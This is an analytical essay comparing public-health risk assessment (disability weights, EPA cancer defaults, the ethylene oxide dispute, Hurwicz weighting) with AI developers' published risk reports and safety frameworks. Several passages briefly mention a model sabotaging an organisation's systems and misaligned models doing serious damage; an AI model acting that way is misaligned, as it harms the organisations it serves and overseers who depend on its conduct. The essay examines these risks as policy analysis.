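Disability weights raise a harder problem when planners use DALYs to choose between treatments. Saving a sighted person with 40 years to live gains 40 healthy years, but saving a blind person with the same life expectancy gains only 32.2, because the study counts each year of blindness as a loss of 0.195 healthy years. Many people find it unacceptable to give the blind person lower priority for that reason. Users of the study can at least see how the 32.2 is calculated and refuse to use it to set priorities between patients.

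### The harms in Anthropic's risk report

The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study covered 291 diseases and injuries. The *Risk Report* published in February 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, covers four kinds of harm. The first two are that someone might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons, or to create new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third is sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automated research, which could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations.

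Anthropic gives its criteria for choosing these in an appendix. It looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to the danger that other technologies already create. It checks each scenario against history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change this. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give little warning, which makes prevention more important.

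Like the DALY, the criterion of damage and likelihood needs a common scale. A footnote refers to "expected" damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all the harms. Anthropic writes that it sometimes makes rough estimates of this sum and otherwise reasons informally. It uses the idea to place sabotage on the list, arguing that if sabotage raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophes themselves.

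But expected damage doesn't explain why the list contains only catastrophes. In an invented example, a pandemic with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people this year has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, while a product that contributes to 2,000 suicides a year has an expected toll of 2,000. Ranked by expected deaths, the suicides should come first. Anthropic lists suicide and self-harm among the subjects of its other research, but keeps them out of its risk reports, which deal only with "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. That restriction is a value judgment that puts a large, sudden loss ahead of an equal or larger one that happens gradually.

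There is good reason to give sudden losses extra weight, because a society can study 2,000 suicides and change the product, whereas it may get no second attempt after a catastrophe. The report's criterion about early warning suggests some extra weight, but the report doesn't state how much. A reader who would give sudden losses no extra weight would want a different list.

### Marginal and absolute risk

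A company also has to decide whether to count harm that would happen without it. Anthropic assesses both the marginal and the absolute risk of each threat. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose. In AI companies' risk reports, absolute risk means the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices.

Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly. Suppose five developers offer the same dangerous help, and together they add a 1 in 100 risk of a catastrophe. A would-be attacker needs only one of them, so if any one developer withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the risk remains almost exactly 1 in 100. Each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is negligible, even though the absolute risk is 1 in 100.

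The developers' marginal risks do not add up to the total risk. If 2 percent of attackers would give up rather than switch to another model, each developer's marginal risk is 2 percent of 1 in 100, or 1 in 5,000. The marginal risks of all five developers then add up to 1 in 1,000, which leaves out nine-tenths of the total risk.

Epidemiologists face the opposite problem when they count the same case under more than one cause. Smoking and asbestos together cause far more lung cancer than either does alone, so removing either one would prevent many of the same cases. If researchers attribute to each all the cases its removal would prevent, the total can exceed the number of people who fell ill. Epidemiologists still consider each estimate useful, but hold that the estimates shouldn't be added together.

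Marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions, such as when a developer wants to know what its own withdrawal would achieve if everyone else carried on. A government that could restrict all five developers at once should not rely on it, because each developer's estimate treats the other four as fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Those risks may indeed be unavoidable for one company acting alone, but the five companies could avoid them by agreeing to stop.

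In its earlier policies, Anthropic committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It changed this in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the version in force since July, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is low, it must also describe how it compares with competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, what the benefits are and what it did to warn the public. When such an argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

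The reason for asking for so much is that "somebody else would do it anyway" is a convenient thing for a company to believe. Anthropic's old promise to pause came with a clause that released it if competitors were less careful. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, think that keeping both would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the new arrangement, partly because a company can now say that the industry-wide risk is unacceptable and still explain why it is going ahead.

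The distinction between marginal and absolute risk made little difference in the February report. Anthropic gave a single rating for novel weapons and stated that it applied to both. Five developers with equally harmless models would each have low marginal and absolute risk.

Absolute risk is also easy to misread. In the February report, it means the risk if every developer behaved like Anthropic, so the actual risk may be higher. Suppose one of the five developers adopts safeguards that would cut the danger to 1 in 1,000 if all five had them, while the other four do nothing. The careful developer can report an absolute risk of 1 in 1,000 and a marginal risk near zero, although the public still faces a risk of about 1 in 100. In its July policy, Anthropic also uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after its own safeguards. An author who uses the term should define it each time and,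 if possible, estimate the risk in the actual world as well.

### Speeding up other developers

Both measures leave out an indirect effect that could be larger than either. In a section on acceleration, Anthropic concedes that by building powerful models it may help other developers build them sooner. They might train their own systems on its models' outputs, which its terms of service forbid, or work out its methods by studying its products. Its commercial success could also attract investment and increase the production of computer chips. The resulting systems might be as dangerous as Anthropic's but lack its safeguards.

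Whether faster AI progress is bad on balance is disputed, and the report gives arguments on each side. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it might bring very advanced AI while computing hardware is still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change. Anthropic doesn't settle the question, and calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk.

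This disclosure is useful because it shows which way the ratings could be wrong and why. It would be more useful with even a rough idea of how wrong they could be. In the example of the five developers, suppose that the first to build a dangerous model brings forward each competitor's model by a year. If the first model's marginal risk is estimated after the competitors catch up, it will look negligible, and the estimate will leave out the extra year of danger that nobody would have faced without that model.

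### Passing a societal cost-benefit test

After assessing the risks, Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It says they keep the company in a position where it could put extra effort into good uses of AI, such as medicine and education, develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform the public and policymakers about what AI can do. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, and literature-search tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

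The report states several of the values behind this conclusion. Anthropic claims credit only for benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole, which is stricter than claiming every benefit that anyone gets from an AI model. It also says it doesn't regard its place at the frontier as something to preserve whatever the consequences. On novel weapons, it acknowledges a difficult trade-off. Blocking every use of its models that might help to create them could slow valuable research in the life sciences, and the company isn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss to society. Because the report states this trade-off, readers who value faster research less, or fear an engineered pandemic more, can see where they disagree.

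The conclusion itself is much harder to examine, because Anthropic doesn't state how much benefit it takes to outweigh a given risk. Suppose a company's work saves 300 lives a year and carries a one-in-100,000 annual chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. The disaster risk amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, so the benefit outweighs the risk if a life saved counts as much as a life lost. If society thinks that killing people is five times as bad as failing to save them, those 100 deaths count as 500, and the risk outweighs the benefit. The Global Burden of Disease study gives its equivalent of this weight in a table heading.

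Who gets the benefits and who bears the risks also matters. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes some of those Claude has helped, including the World Health Organization's Africa office, which now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, and a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet*. An engineered pandemic would also kill people who had never used Claude or agreed to the risk. Economists often let one person's gain offset another's loss if the total is positive, but many people would reject that when the loss is death. In stating the test, Anthropic doesn't say whether it allows such offsetting or whether it counts people not yet born. If they count, they would dominate the calculation for a disaster that caused human extinction.

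A cost-benefit test also needs an alternative to compare against. Anthropic discusses ceasing to be a frontier company, which it thinks would give up an opportunity that is hard to replace. It does not compare its actual conduct with, for example, releasing models six months later. Even if a company's existence is better than its absence, the company could still be taking risks that it would avoid by moving more slowly.

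Anthropic also treats indirect effects unevenly in the comparison. It counts indirect benefits of being at the frontier, such as competitors copying its safety practices, but leaves the main indirect risk, acceleration, out of its ratings and mentions it as a caveat. The conclusion appears with this caveat near the end of the report, but without it in the executive summary, which more people will read.

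Anthropic would answer some of this by saying that precision is unnecessary while the risks are low. If the expected deaths in the example were 1 instead of 100, the company would pass at either five to one or a hundred to one, and there would be no need to argue over the rate. The report makes a similar point when it notes that the section on benefits may have to carry more weight if the risks rise. This is reasonable, but it depends on the risk ratings being right. The outside evaluator METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Omitting the exchange rate becomes harder to justify as the ratings rise.

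### Harms without an owner

A cost-benefit test can weigh only the harms on its list. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that company frameworks systematically leave out whole classes of harm, which he calls "orphan risks". He finds that a risk tends to stay in a company's framework if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if addressing it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. Maynard discloses that the paper began as a draft by an Anthropic model, which he then rewrote.

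His main example is persuasion, meaning the use of AI to change what people believe. OpenAI included it in its first framework in December 2023, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company limited the framework to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, decided that persuasion didn't fit, and removed it. In May 2026 it published a separate document to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, and that document included a similar category called harmful manipulation.

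Maynard observes that there is little evidence that persuasion suddenly became more dangerous in between. Regulators had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. The episode is good evidence that the choice of harms depends on who chooses, since the company and the technology were much the same. It doesn't show that the regulators chose better, because their list reflects value judgments too.

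"Orphan" is also slightly too strong a word, because OpenAI still had usage policies against manipulation and still investigated misuse. But it dropped its public commitments, including the thresholds and the promise to act when a model crossed one. Those commitments are what matter to readers of published risk estimates, who otherwise can't tell a risk that a company manages quietly from one it has forgotten.

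The severity threshold is especially likely to exclude persuasion. No single false belief kills thousands of people, and it is hard to attribute the outcome of an election to one AI model. The Global Burden of Disease study would not count this harm either, because a manipulated citizen has lost no health. Maynard proposes defining risk more broadly, as a threat to something people value. That definition would include persuasion, but it would also include almost everything else, and a company would still have to decide what to work on first.

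Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards than dividing its effort among many, and that some of those safeguards will also work against other risks. Protecting a model from theft, for example, helps against every kind of misuse by thieves. Burden-of-disease researchers can cover 291 causes because hospitals, registries and surveys already collect data on most of them. An AI company that wants to know whether its model could help somebody make a weapon has to design its own test, and shallow tests of 291 risks would be of little use.

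The argument is weaker when a company draws a general conclusion from the short list. The table of contents of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" in its case on misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) rejects this claim. He welcomes the company's reporting of both absolute and marginal risk, but notes that it lists eight ways a misaligned model might do serious damage and explains why each is unlikely. If the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, success against them is poor evidence that the safeguards would work against a ninth that nobody thought of.

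Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. Anthropic had earlier removed references to cyber operations, and to radiological and nuclear weapons, from its policy. Williams and Freund point out that the company gave no explanation, and suggest that it may no longer think these risks likely to be catastrophic. They may be right, but even as specialists in such policies they had to guess. Readers can see the published criteria for putting a threat on the list, but not which criterion a particular threat failed.

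Outsiders can supply a longer list. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked 272 experts which AI risks matter most and who is responsible for dealing with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see how others answered and then answer again. The risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. A company could take such a list and write one line beside each risk it left out, stating whether it thought the damage too small, the role of AI too minor or the problem better handled elsewhere. That would fill a page or two of a report that now runs to 186 pages, without making the analysis of the main threats shallower.

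## Stating how cautious the assumptions are

An author who has chosen which harms to count still has to estimate them, usually from incomplete evidence. Public-health agencies tend to fill the gaps with cautious default assumptions, and AI companies have begun to do something similar. Readers need to know how cautious an estimate is, because a figure that is probably too high by a factor of two calls for a different response from one that is probably too high by a factor of fifty.

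### EPA's cancer defaults

The town's figure of one in 100,000 relies on three cautious assumptions that EPA has long used for cancer: that risk falls in a straight line with dose down to low doses, that the chemical's potency is at the upper bound of its estimate, and that exposure is at the high end.

The straight line differs from an older method. In the early 1950s, Fitzhugh and Lehman of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting limits for pesticide residues by dividing a dose that had no observed effect on animals by 100. They allowed a factor of 10 because people might be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. According to the National Research Council, they claimed only "reasonable certainty of no harm" and did not try to estimate a probability. Their method assumes that every poison has a threshold.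 Regulators did not accept this for carcinogens, because even one molecule might slightly raise the chance of a tumour.

If no dose is safe, the agency has to estimate the risk at the dose people receive. Suppose its best estimate from the rat experiment is that 2.5 milligrams per kilogram per day would give tumours to an extra 10 percent of animals. A straight line from that point to zero has a slope of 0.1/2.5, or 0.04. But the experiment used few rats, so the dose that causes that increase could plausibly be as low as 1.67 milligrams. Using this lower limit gives a slope of 0.06, which is the upper-bound potency in the town's calculation.

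The upper bound raises the estimate by only half. The straight line can matter far more, because the town's dose is 10,000 times lower than 1.67 milligrams and nobody has any data in between. If risk rose with the square of the dose instead, the risk at the town's dose would be one in a billion. If the chemical has a threshold above that dose, the risk would be zero. (A straight line isn't the most cautious choice possible. A curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens would give a higher risk.)

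A high-end exposure estimate assumes that a person takes in more of the chemical than most people do. The agency assumed that a resident drinks two litres of the town's water every day for a lifetime, although many residents will drink less or move away.

### The complaint that nobody measured the caution

EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines warned that the standard model's result was an upper limit and that the true risk "may be as low as zero". Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) quote this warning in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions* and argue that it doesn't tell readers enough. Assessors multiply cautious values together, so the final figure can greatly overstate the risk, but neither the officials who use it nor the public learn by how much.

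Barnard and Morgan were lawyers at a Washington firm, and McClellan had been president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, so they were not neutral. But others without those connections had made the same complaint. The National Research Council warned in 1994 that officials might be "operating in the dark" about how cautious an estimate was if they had no analysis of the uncertainty. In 1996 the White House budget office told agencies that risk assessments should not reflect "unstated or unsupported preferences" for protecting health. It wanted readers to be able to repeat an analysis and measure the effect of each key assumption.

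Barnard and colleagues also object that the defaults were older than much of the science. In a pesticide case in the 1970s, EPA's lawyers asked a hearing officer to accept a set of general principles about cancer as facts that needed no further proof. The officer refused, but EPA adopted the idea in its 1976 interim guidelines. Barnard and colleagues think the agency should use a default only where it has no relevant data, and should then estimate how much the default changes the result.

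Defenders of defaults reply that an agency can't finish an assessment without them. In the National Research Council's view, the question is which defaults to use and when to depart from them. The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* adds that regulators get little or no short-term feedback, since cancers can take decades to appear. An agency that underestimated a risk might not find out until many people were ill.

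Cautious assumptions also protect people who are more sensitive than average. Laboratory rats of one strain are much more alike than the residents of a town, who include infants and people with damaged livers. If the chemical's potency in an average adult is a third of the upper bound, an infant who is three times as sensitive faces the full upper-bound risk. As in the argument from inductive risk, an unnecessary filter may also be a much smaller loss than a case of cancer. *When Certainty Becomes a Weapon*, from the environmental-health newsletter cehnetwork, calls precaution "a moral and practical imperative" for a regulator that has to protect people before the evidence is complete.

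These are good reasons to act cautiously, but they don't justify leaving the caution undisclosed. An official who sees a risk estimate of one in 100,000 may add a safety margin, unaware that the assessor has already added one. Or, having heard that such figures are exaggerated, she may ignore a real risk. She could avoid both mistakes if the assessor gave a central estimate beside the cautious one, and a separate figure for infants when they are the reason for the caution.

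An assessor can't assume that readers would all choose the same degree of caution either. The 1994 committee debated at length which principles should govern the choice of defaults but could not reach a consensus. In separate papers appended to its report, Adam Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism", and McClellan and Warner North argued for making full use of the scientific evidence.

### How caution compounds

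Suppose a risk is the product of three uncertain factors, such as a chemical's potency, how much of it people drink and how sensitive they are to it. Assume that the factors are independent and that each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.7. Each factor is then as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the 95th percentile of each factor is e^(1.645 × 0.7), or about 3.2 times its median. A cautious assessor might use the 95th percentile for all three factors. Multiplying them gives about 32 times the median risk.

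The actual 95th percentile of the risk is much lower. When independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of factors. Here that standard deviation is 0.7 × √3, or 1.21, so the 95th percentile of the product is e^(1.645 × 1.21), or 7.3 times the median. The assessor's figure is more than four times as high and falls at about the 99.8th percentile. A reader told that the assessor had used 95th percentiles would probably think the true risk had a 5 percent chance of exceeding the assessor's figure, when the chance is about 0.2 percent.

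Multiplying favourable values understates a risk in the same way. If the assessor uses the 5th percentile of each factor, her result is one thirty-second of the median, and the true risk is almost certainly higher.

| Values used for the three factors | Estimate relative to the median risk | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| All at the 95th percentile | 32 times | 0.2% |
| Two at the 95th, one at the median | 10 times | 3% |
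| One at the 95th, two at the median | 3.2 times | 17% |
| All at the median | the same | 50% |
| All at the 5th percentile | 1/32 | 99.8% |

Using the median for everything has a drawback too. A lognormal risk has a long upper tail, so its average is higher than its median, in this case 2.1 times as high. An agency estimating how many cancers to expect should use the average, because using medians would give it less than half the expected number.

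Uneven caution can also make an agency tackle the wrong problem first. Suppose the assessor has little data on chemical A, so she uses the 95th percentile for all three factors and publishes a risk of 32 in a million. She has enough data on chemical B to publish an accurate estimate of 10 in a million. Chemical A looks about three times as risky, but its average risk is only 2.1 in a million, so chemical B should cause nearly five times as many cancers among the same number of people.

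The calculation assumes that the three factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the risk. Real factors are often partly correlated. Infants, for example, may be more sensitive to a chemical and also drink more water for their weight.

An assessor who has a distribution for each factor can avoid the problem by simulation. She draws a value for each factor at random, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and reads the 95th percentile from the results. Simulation doesn't help much with the choice between a straight line and a threshold, because the probability that a threshold exists would itself be a judgment. She can instead run the simulation with each and publish both results.

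Authors who multiply probabilities along a path to an AI catastrophe face the same problem. If each of five steps has a probability of 50 percent, the catastrophe has a probability of 3.1 percent. A slightly optimistic author who gives each step 40 percent gets 1 percent, and a slightly pessimistic one who gives each step 60 percent gets 7.8 percent. A reviewer would not find any single step unreasonable, but the highest estimate is almost eight times the lowest.

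### The 2025 executive order

The complaint about hidden caution became US policy in May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, federal employees must be open about how likely their assumptions are, document how uncertainty passes through their models, and mention any material assumptions when they communicate a model's results. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

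One of the order's examples is an opinion that the National Marine Fisheries Service based on a worst-case projection of the North Atlantic right whale population. The agency thought the projection was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned the opinion. Another example is a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal by the end of the century than the estimated recoverable reserves.

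The disclosure rules are sensible, and resemble what Barnard and colleagues had asked for. The restriction on precaution is less even-handed because no matching rule restricts overly favourable assumptions. An assessor who multiplied three 5th percentiles would have to disclose this but could still rely on the result. The order also does not define "overly precautionary". Each agency puts a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so the phrase's meaning in a dispute could depend on who holds power.

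In November 2025, EPA put online the default values it uses to review new chemicals, such as how much of a chemical stays in factory equipment before cleaning, as the occupational-health association AIHA reported in *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025). Anyone who thinks a default is wrong can now look it up and argue for another value. The agency has moved more slowly on the order as a whole. It was still working on ways to measure whether its efforts were effective, according to its *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026).

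In December 2025 EPA also reopened its assessment of formaldehyde, as the lawyer Zaleski (2026) describes in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*. Citing the order, EPA proposed to stop using toxicity values from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), its central programme for assessing chemicals, but kept its finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. This is useful to readers because a conclusion that holds under both sets of assumptions doesn't depend on whether the original ones were too cautious.

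The courts have also limited one cautious assumption. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026). Among other things, the court rejected the assumption that workers wear no protective equipment where the record indicates that they do. That November, EPA sent a rule making related changes to the White House for review, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The assumption about protective equipment is partly about how people respond to a danger, so evidence about behaviour can correct it, which isn't true of a straight-line assumption.

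### The dispute over ethylene oxide

EPA took its most far-reaching step in April 2026, when its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told the agency's offices in a memo to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS (Fotouhi, 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*). He argued that when assessors stack many cautious assumptions, the "safe" level they calculate can fall orders of magnitude below what occurs in nature. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that is used to sterilize medical equipment and that the human body also produces. Critics had pointed out that the IRIS value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the natural level in the body.

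The comparison is striking but doesn't show that the value is wrong. Suppose the value is the amount that adds a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. If risk rises in proportion to the amount, 10,000 times as much would add a risk of 1 in 100. It may be hard to believe that natural ethylene oxide causes that much cancer, but many cancers have no known cause, and a substance the body makes can still be harmful.

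Fotouhi quantifies the effect of only some of the assumptions. He cites EPA's finding that two choices, the dose-response model and the use of a statistical upper limit, made the IRIS value up to five times too low. A factor of five is far less than 10,000, and the memo doesn't calculate how much the other assumptions contribute. He then restates the finding in brackets as "five times safer", without the "up to". A reader who remembers the bracketed version will mistake the most favourable result for the expected one. Critics of IRIS complain about the opposite mistake, treating the least favourable result as the expected one.

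Even a fivefold difference in estimated potency can determine whether a plant meets a risk benchmark. If the IRIS value implies a lifetime cancer risk of 4 in 10,000 for people near a sterilizing plant, a value one-fifth as high implies a risk of 0.8 in 10,000. EPA's traditional benchmark for the most exposed person is about 1 in 10,000, so the plant would pass only with the lower value.

The memo's critics defend the IRIS value. In *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi (2026) points out that the assessment took ten years and went through independent review. She adds that a National Academies committee supported EPA's method in 2025, and that a recent draft by California's environmental health agency reached the same conclusions. The news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the memo, reported that Fotouhi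 had been a lawyer for Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA replied that he had met his ethical obligations.

Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for EPA, chemical companies and environmental groups, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a regulation could now cite the memo. In The Daily Signal's *'FAKE NEWS': EPA Sets the Record Straight*, an EPA spokeswoman called such criticism "lazy nonsense" because ignoring a binding rule is still illegal. *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), by the campaign group NRDC, describes EPA's actions as part of a "War to Promote Cancer". That phrase describes a motive and doesn't help anyone decide whether the value is five times too low.

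The critics have the stronger case on ethylene oxide, because they can point to outside reviewers who examined the evidence, while the memo mostly repeats objections. Fotouhi's general point about stacking is still arithmetically correct. Readers may be unable to tell how cautious an assessment is even when it has passed every review.

EPA has proposed to withdraw part of its 2024 limits on ethylene oxide, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* explains that the proposal to rescind the risk-based limits rests on a reading of the Clean Air Act under which EPA had no authority to review the risk again in 2024. If the courts accept that reading, EPA could rescind the risk-based limits even if the IRIS value is correct.

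Fotouhi's memo also moves toxicity work from IRIS to the offices that write regulations. He argues that choosing a dose-response curve or a safety factor involves policy judgments, and that each office knows what its own laws require. He is right about the policy judgments, but the 1983 committee's worry that assessors would adjust their caution to suit a regulation is more pressing when the same office assesses toxicity and writes the regulation. Two offices could also publish different potencies for the same chemical. Each would then need to state which defaults it used and why they differed from the other's, or readers would mistake a difference in policy for a difference in evidence.

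### Precautionary classification of AI models

AI companies use something like a default when they can't tell how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with "High" capability in biology, which means it could meaningfully help people with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for its user, as High in this area, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same with GPT-5 the following month.

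Precautionary classification makes sense when a company can't safely run the experiment that would show whether a model is dangerous. The most direct test would be to ask novices to make a weapon with the model's help, so developers rely on written questions, expert reviews and harmless laboratory tasks instead. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, it spends money on monitoring and refuses some questions from honest biologists, but a great many people could die if it wrongly treats a dangerous model as safe. As with EPA's straight-line assumption, anyone who wants to relax the rule has to produce the evidence.

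Readers can easily mistake such a classification for a finding. Someone who counts High models to show that AI can already help to make weapons would overstate the evidence. OpenAI's statement guards against this, as EPA's 1986 warning guarded against taking an upper limit for an estimate, but neither gives a probability. Readers learn that the model might not be High, but not whether OpenAI puts the chance at 10 percent or 90 percent. Even a rough figure would help, as would a note of which test results would change the classification.

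A cautious assumption about capability can also hide an optimistic one elsewhere in a company's estimate. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous and its safeguards would stop 90 percent of misuse attempts. If the company treats the danger as certain but assumes the safeguards would stop 99 percent, it overstates the chance of danger by a factor of 3.3 and understates the share of attempts that get through by a factor of 10. The estimated risk is then a third of what it should be, although the company can truthfully say that it took a precautionary approach to the model's capability.

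### A die with three unseen faces

Putting any single number on such a chance may suggest more knowledge than anybody has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has only three faces visible. One of the visible faces has a star and two are blank, while the hidden three could have anything on them.

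If none of the unseen faces has a star, the chance of rolling one is 1/6. If all three do, it is 4/6. Somebody who assumed that the unseen faces were like the visible ones would say 1/3, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't show that half the die is unknown. Lohn calls the low figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The high figure is Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome, and the gap between the two figures is ignorance.

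Lohn thinks this gap may explain part of the disagreement about AI. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Lohn shows that the two groups could in theory agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Both might give catastrophe a Belief of 0.0005, while the evidence against it is worth 0.4995 to the sceptics and only 0.0015 to the concerned group. Dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides then gives 0.001 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. The groups' arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did.

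Lohn proposes that policymakers ask experts for a probability as usual, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An author can answer the same questions about her own estimate in two sentences.

Belief and Plausibility are true limits on the chance of a star, but Lohn warns that they can fail to bound a probability when an analyst combines experts who contradict each other. Suppose one expert is 15 percent confident in a catastrophe and another is 20 percent. If their remaining confidence is pure ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32, because each expert adds evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If the remainder is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is only 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. An author who publishes a combined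 figure should therefore state how she treated the remainder and which rule she used.

### Giving optimism a weight

It is honest to report a range from 1/6 to 4/6, but someone deciding whether to pay for protection against a star also needs a way to choose within it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one in 1951. The Hurwicz rule gives the best case a weight between 0 and 1, which measures the decision-maker's optimism, and gives the worst case the rest. Hurwicz applied it to the outcomes of different actions, but it works the same way for a range of probabilities when the size of the harm is fixed.

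If a star is the harmful outcome, a fairly optimistic person might give the low end of the range a weight of 0.8. Her estimate is then 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, or 0.27. A pessimist who gives the low end a weight of 0.2 gets 0.57. They have seen the same three faces and agree about the range, so the difference comes entirely from their attitudes. A person who answers 1/3 is acting as if she had given the low end a weight of two-thirds, whether or not she thinks of herself as an optimist.

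The rule also describes publishing only an upper bound. If the town's true risk is somewhere between zero and one in 100,000, an agency that announces one in 100,000 gives the low end no weight. It might have good reasons for that, but if it stated the weight, readers could see the choice, and a council that preferred a weight of 0.5 could halve the figure.

The Hurwicz rule does not produce a probability. Suppose one person loses money on a star and another loses money on a blank, and both give their own best case a weight of 0.8. The first uses 0.27 for the chance of a star and the second uses 0.43 for the chance of no star. These add up to 0.7, but the probabilities of a star and no star must add up to 1. An author who publishes a Hurwicz figure should therefore call it a cautious or optimistic planning value and print the range beside it.

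The rule also becomes less informative as ignorance grows, because the result then depends almost entirely on how optimistic the chosen weight is. If the concerned group's hypothetical evidence puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 0.0005 and 0.9985, a weight of 0.8 on the low end gives 0.20 and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.80. Because the rule ignores everything between the two ends, an author can also change the result a great deal by including one far-fetched possibility in the range.

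An author who doesn't want to choose a weight for readers can publish the weight at which the decision changes. Suppose protection against a star is worth buying if the chance is above 0.4. The Hurwicz figure falls to 0.4 when the weight on the low end is 0.53, so only people less optimistic than that should buy the protection. Readers can then argue about whether 0.53 is too optimistic for that harm, without having to guess how optimistic the author was.

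## Stating what response the estimate assumes

People who see a danger coming may reduce it. An estimate's assumptions about their response often matter more than how cautious its assumptions are about the danger itself.

### The response formula

Suppose that governments and companies will either respond strongly to a danger or fail to. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

P = r × a + (1 − r) × b

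where r is the chance of a strong response, a is the risk with that response and b is the risk without it.

Suppose the risk is 5 percent with a strong response and 25 percent without one. An author who gives the strong response a 70 percent chance estimates the overall risk at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25, or 11 percent. An author who gives it a 30 percent chance estimates 19 percent. They have the same evidence about the hazard and agree about how well a response would work, but differ in how optimistic they are that people will act. A reader who saw only the totals would probably think they had interpreted the technical evidence differently.

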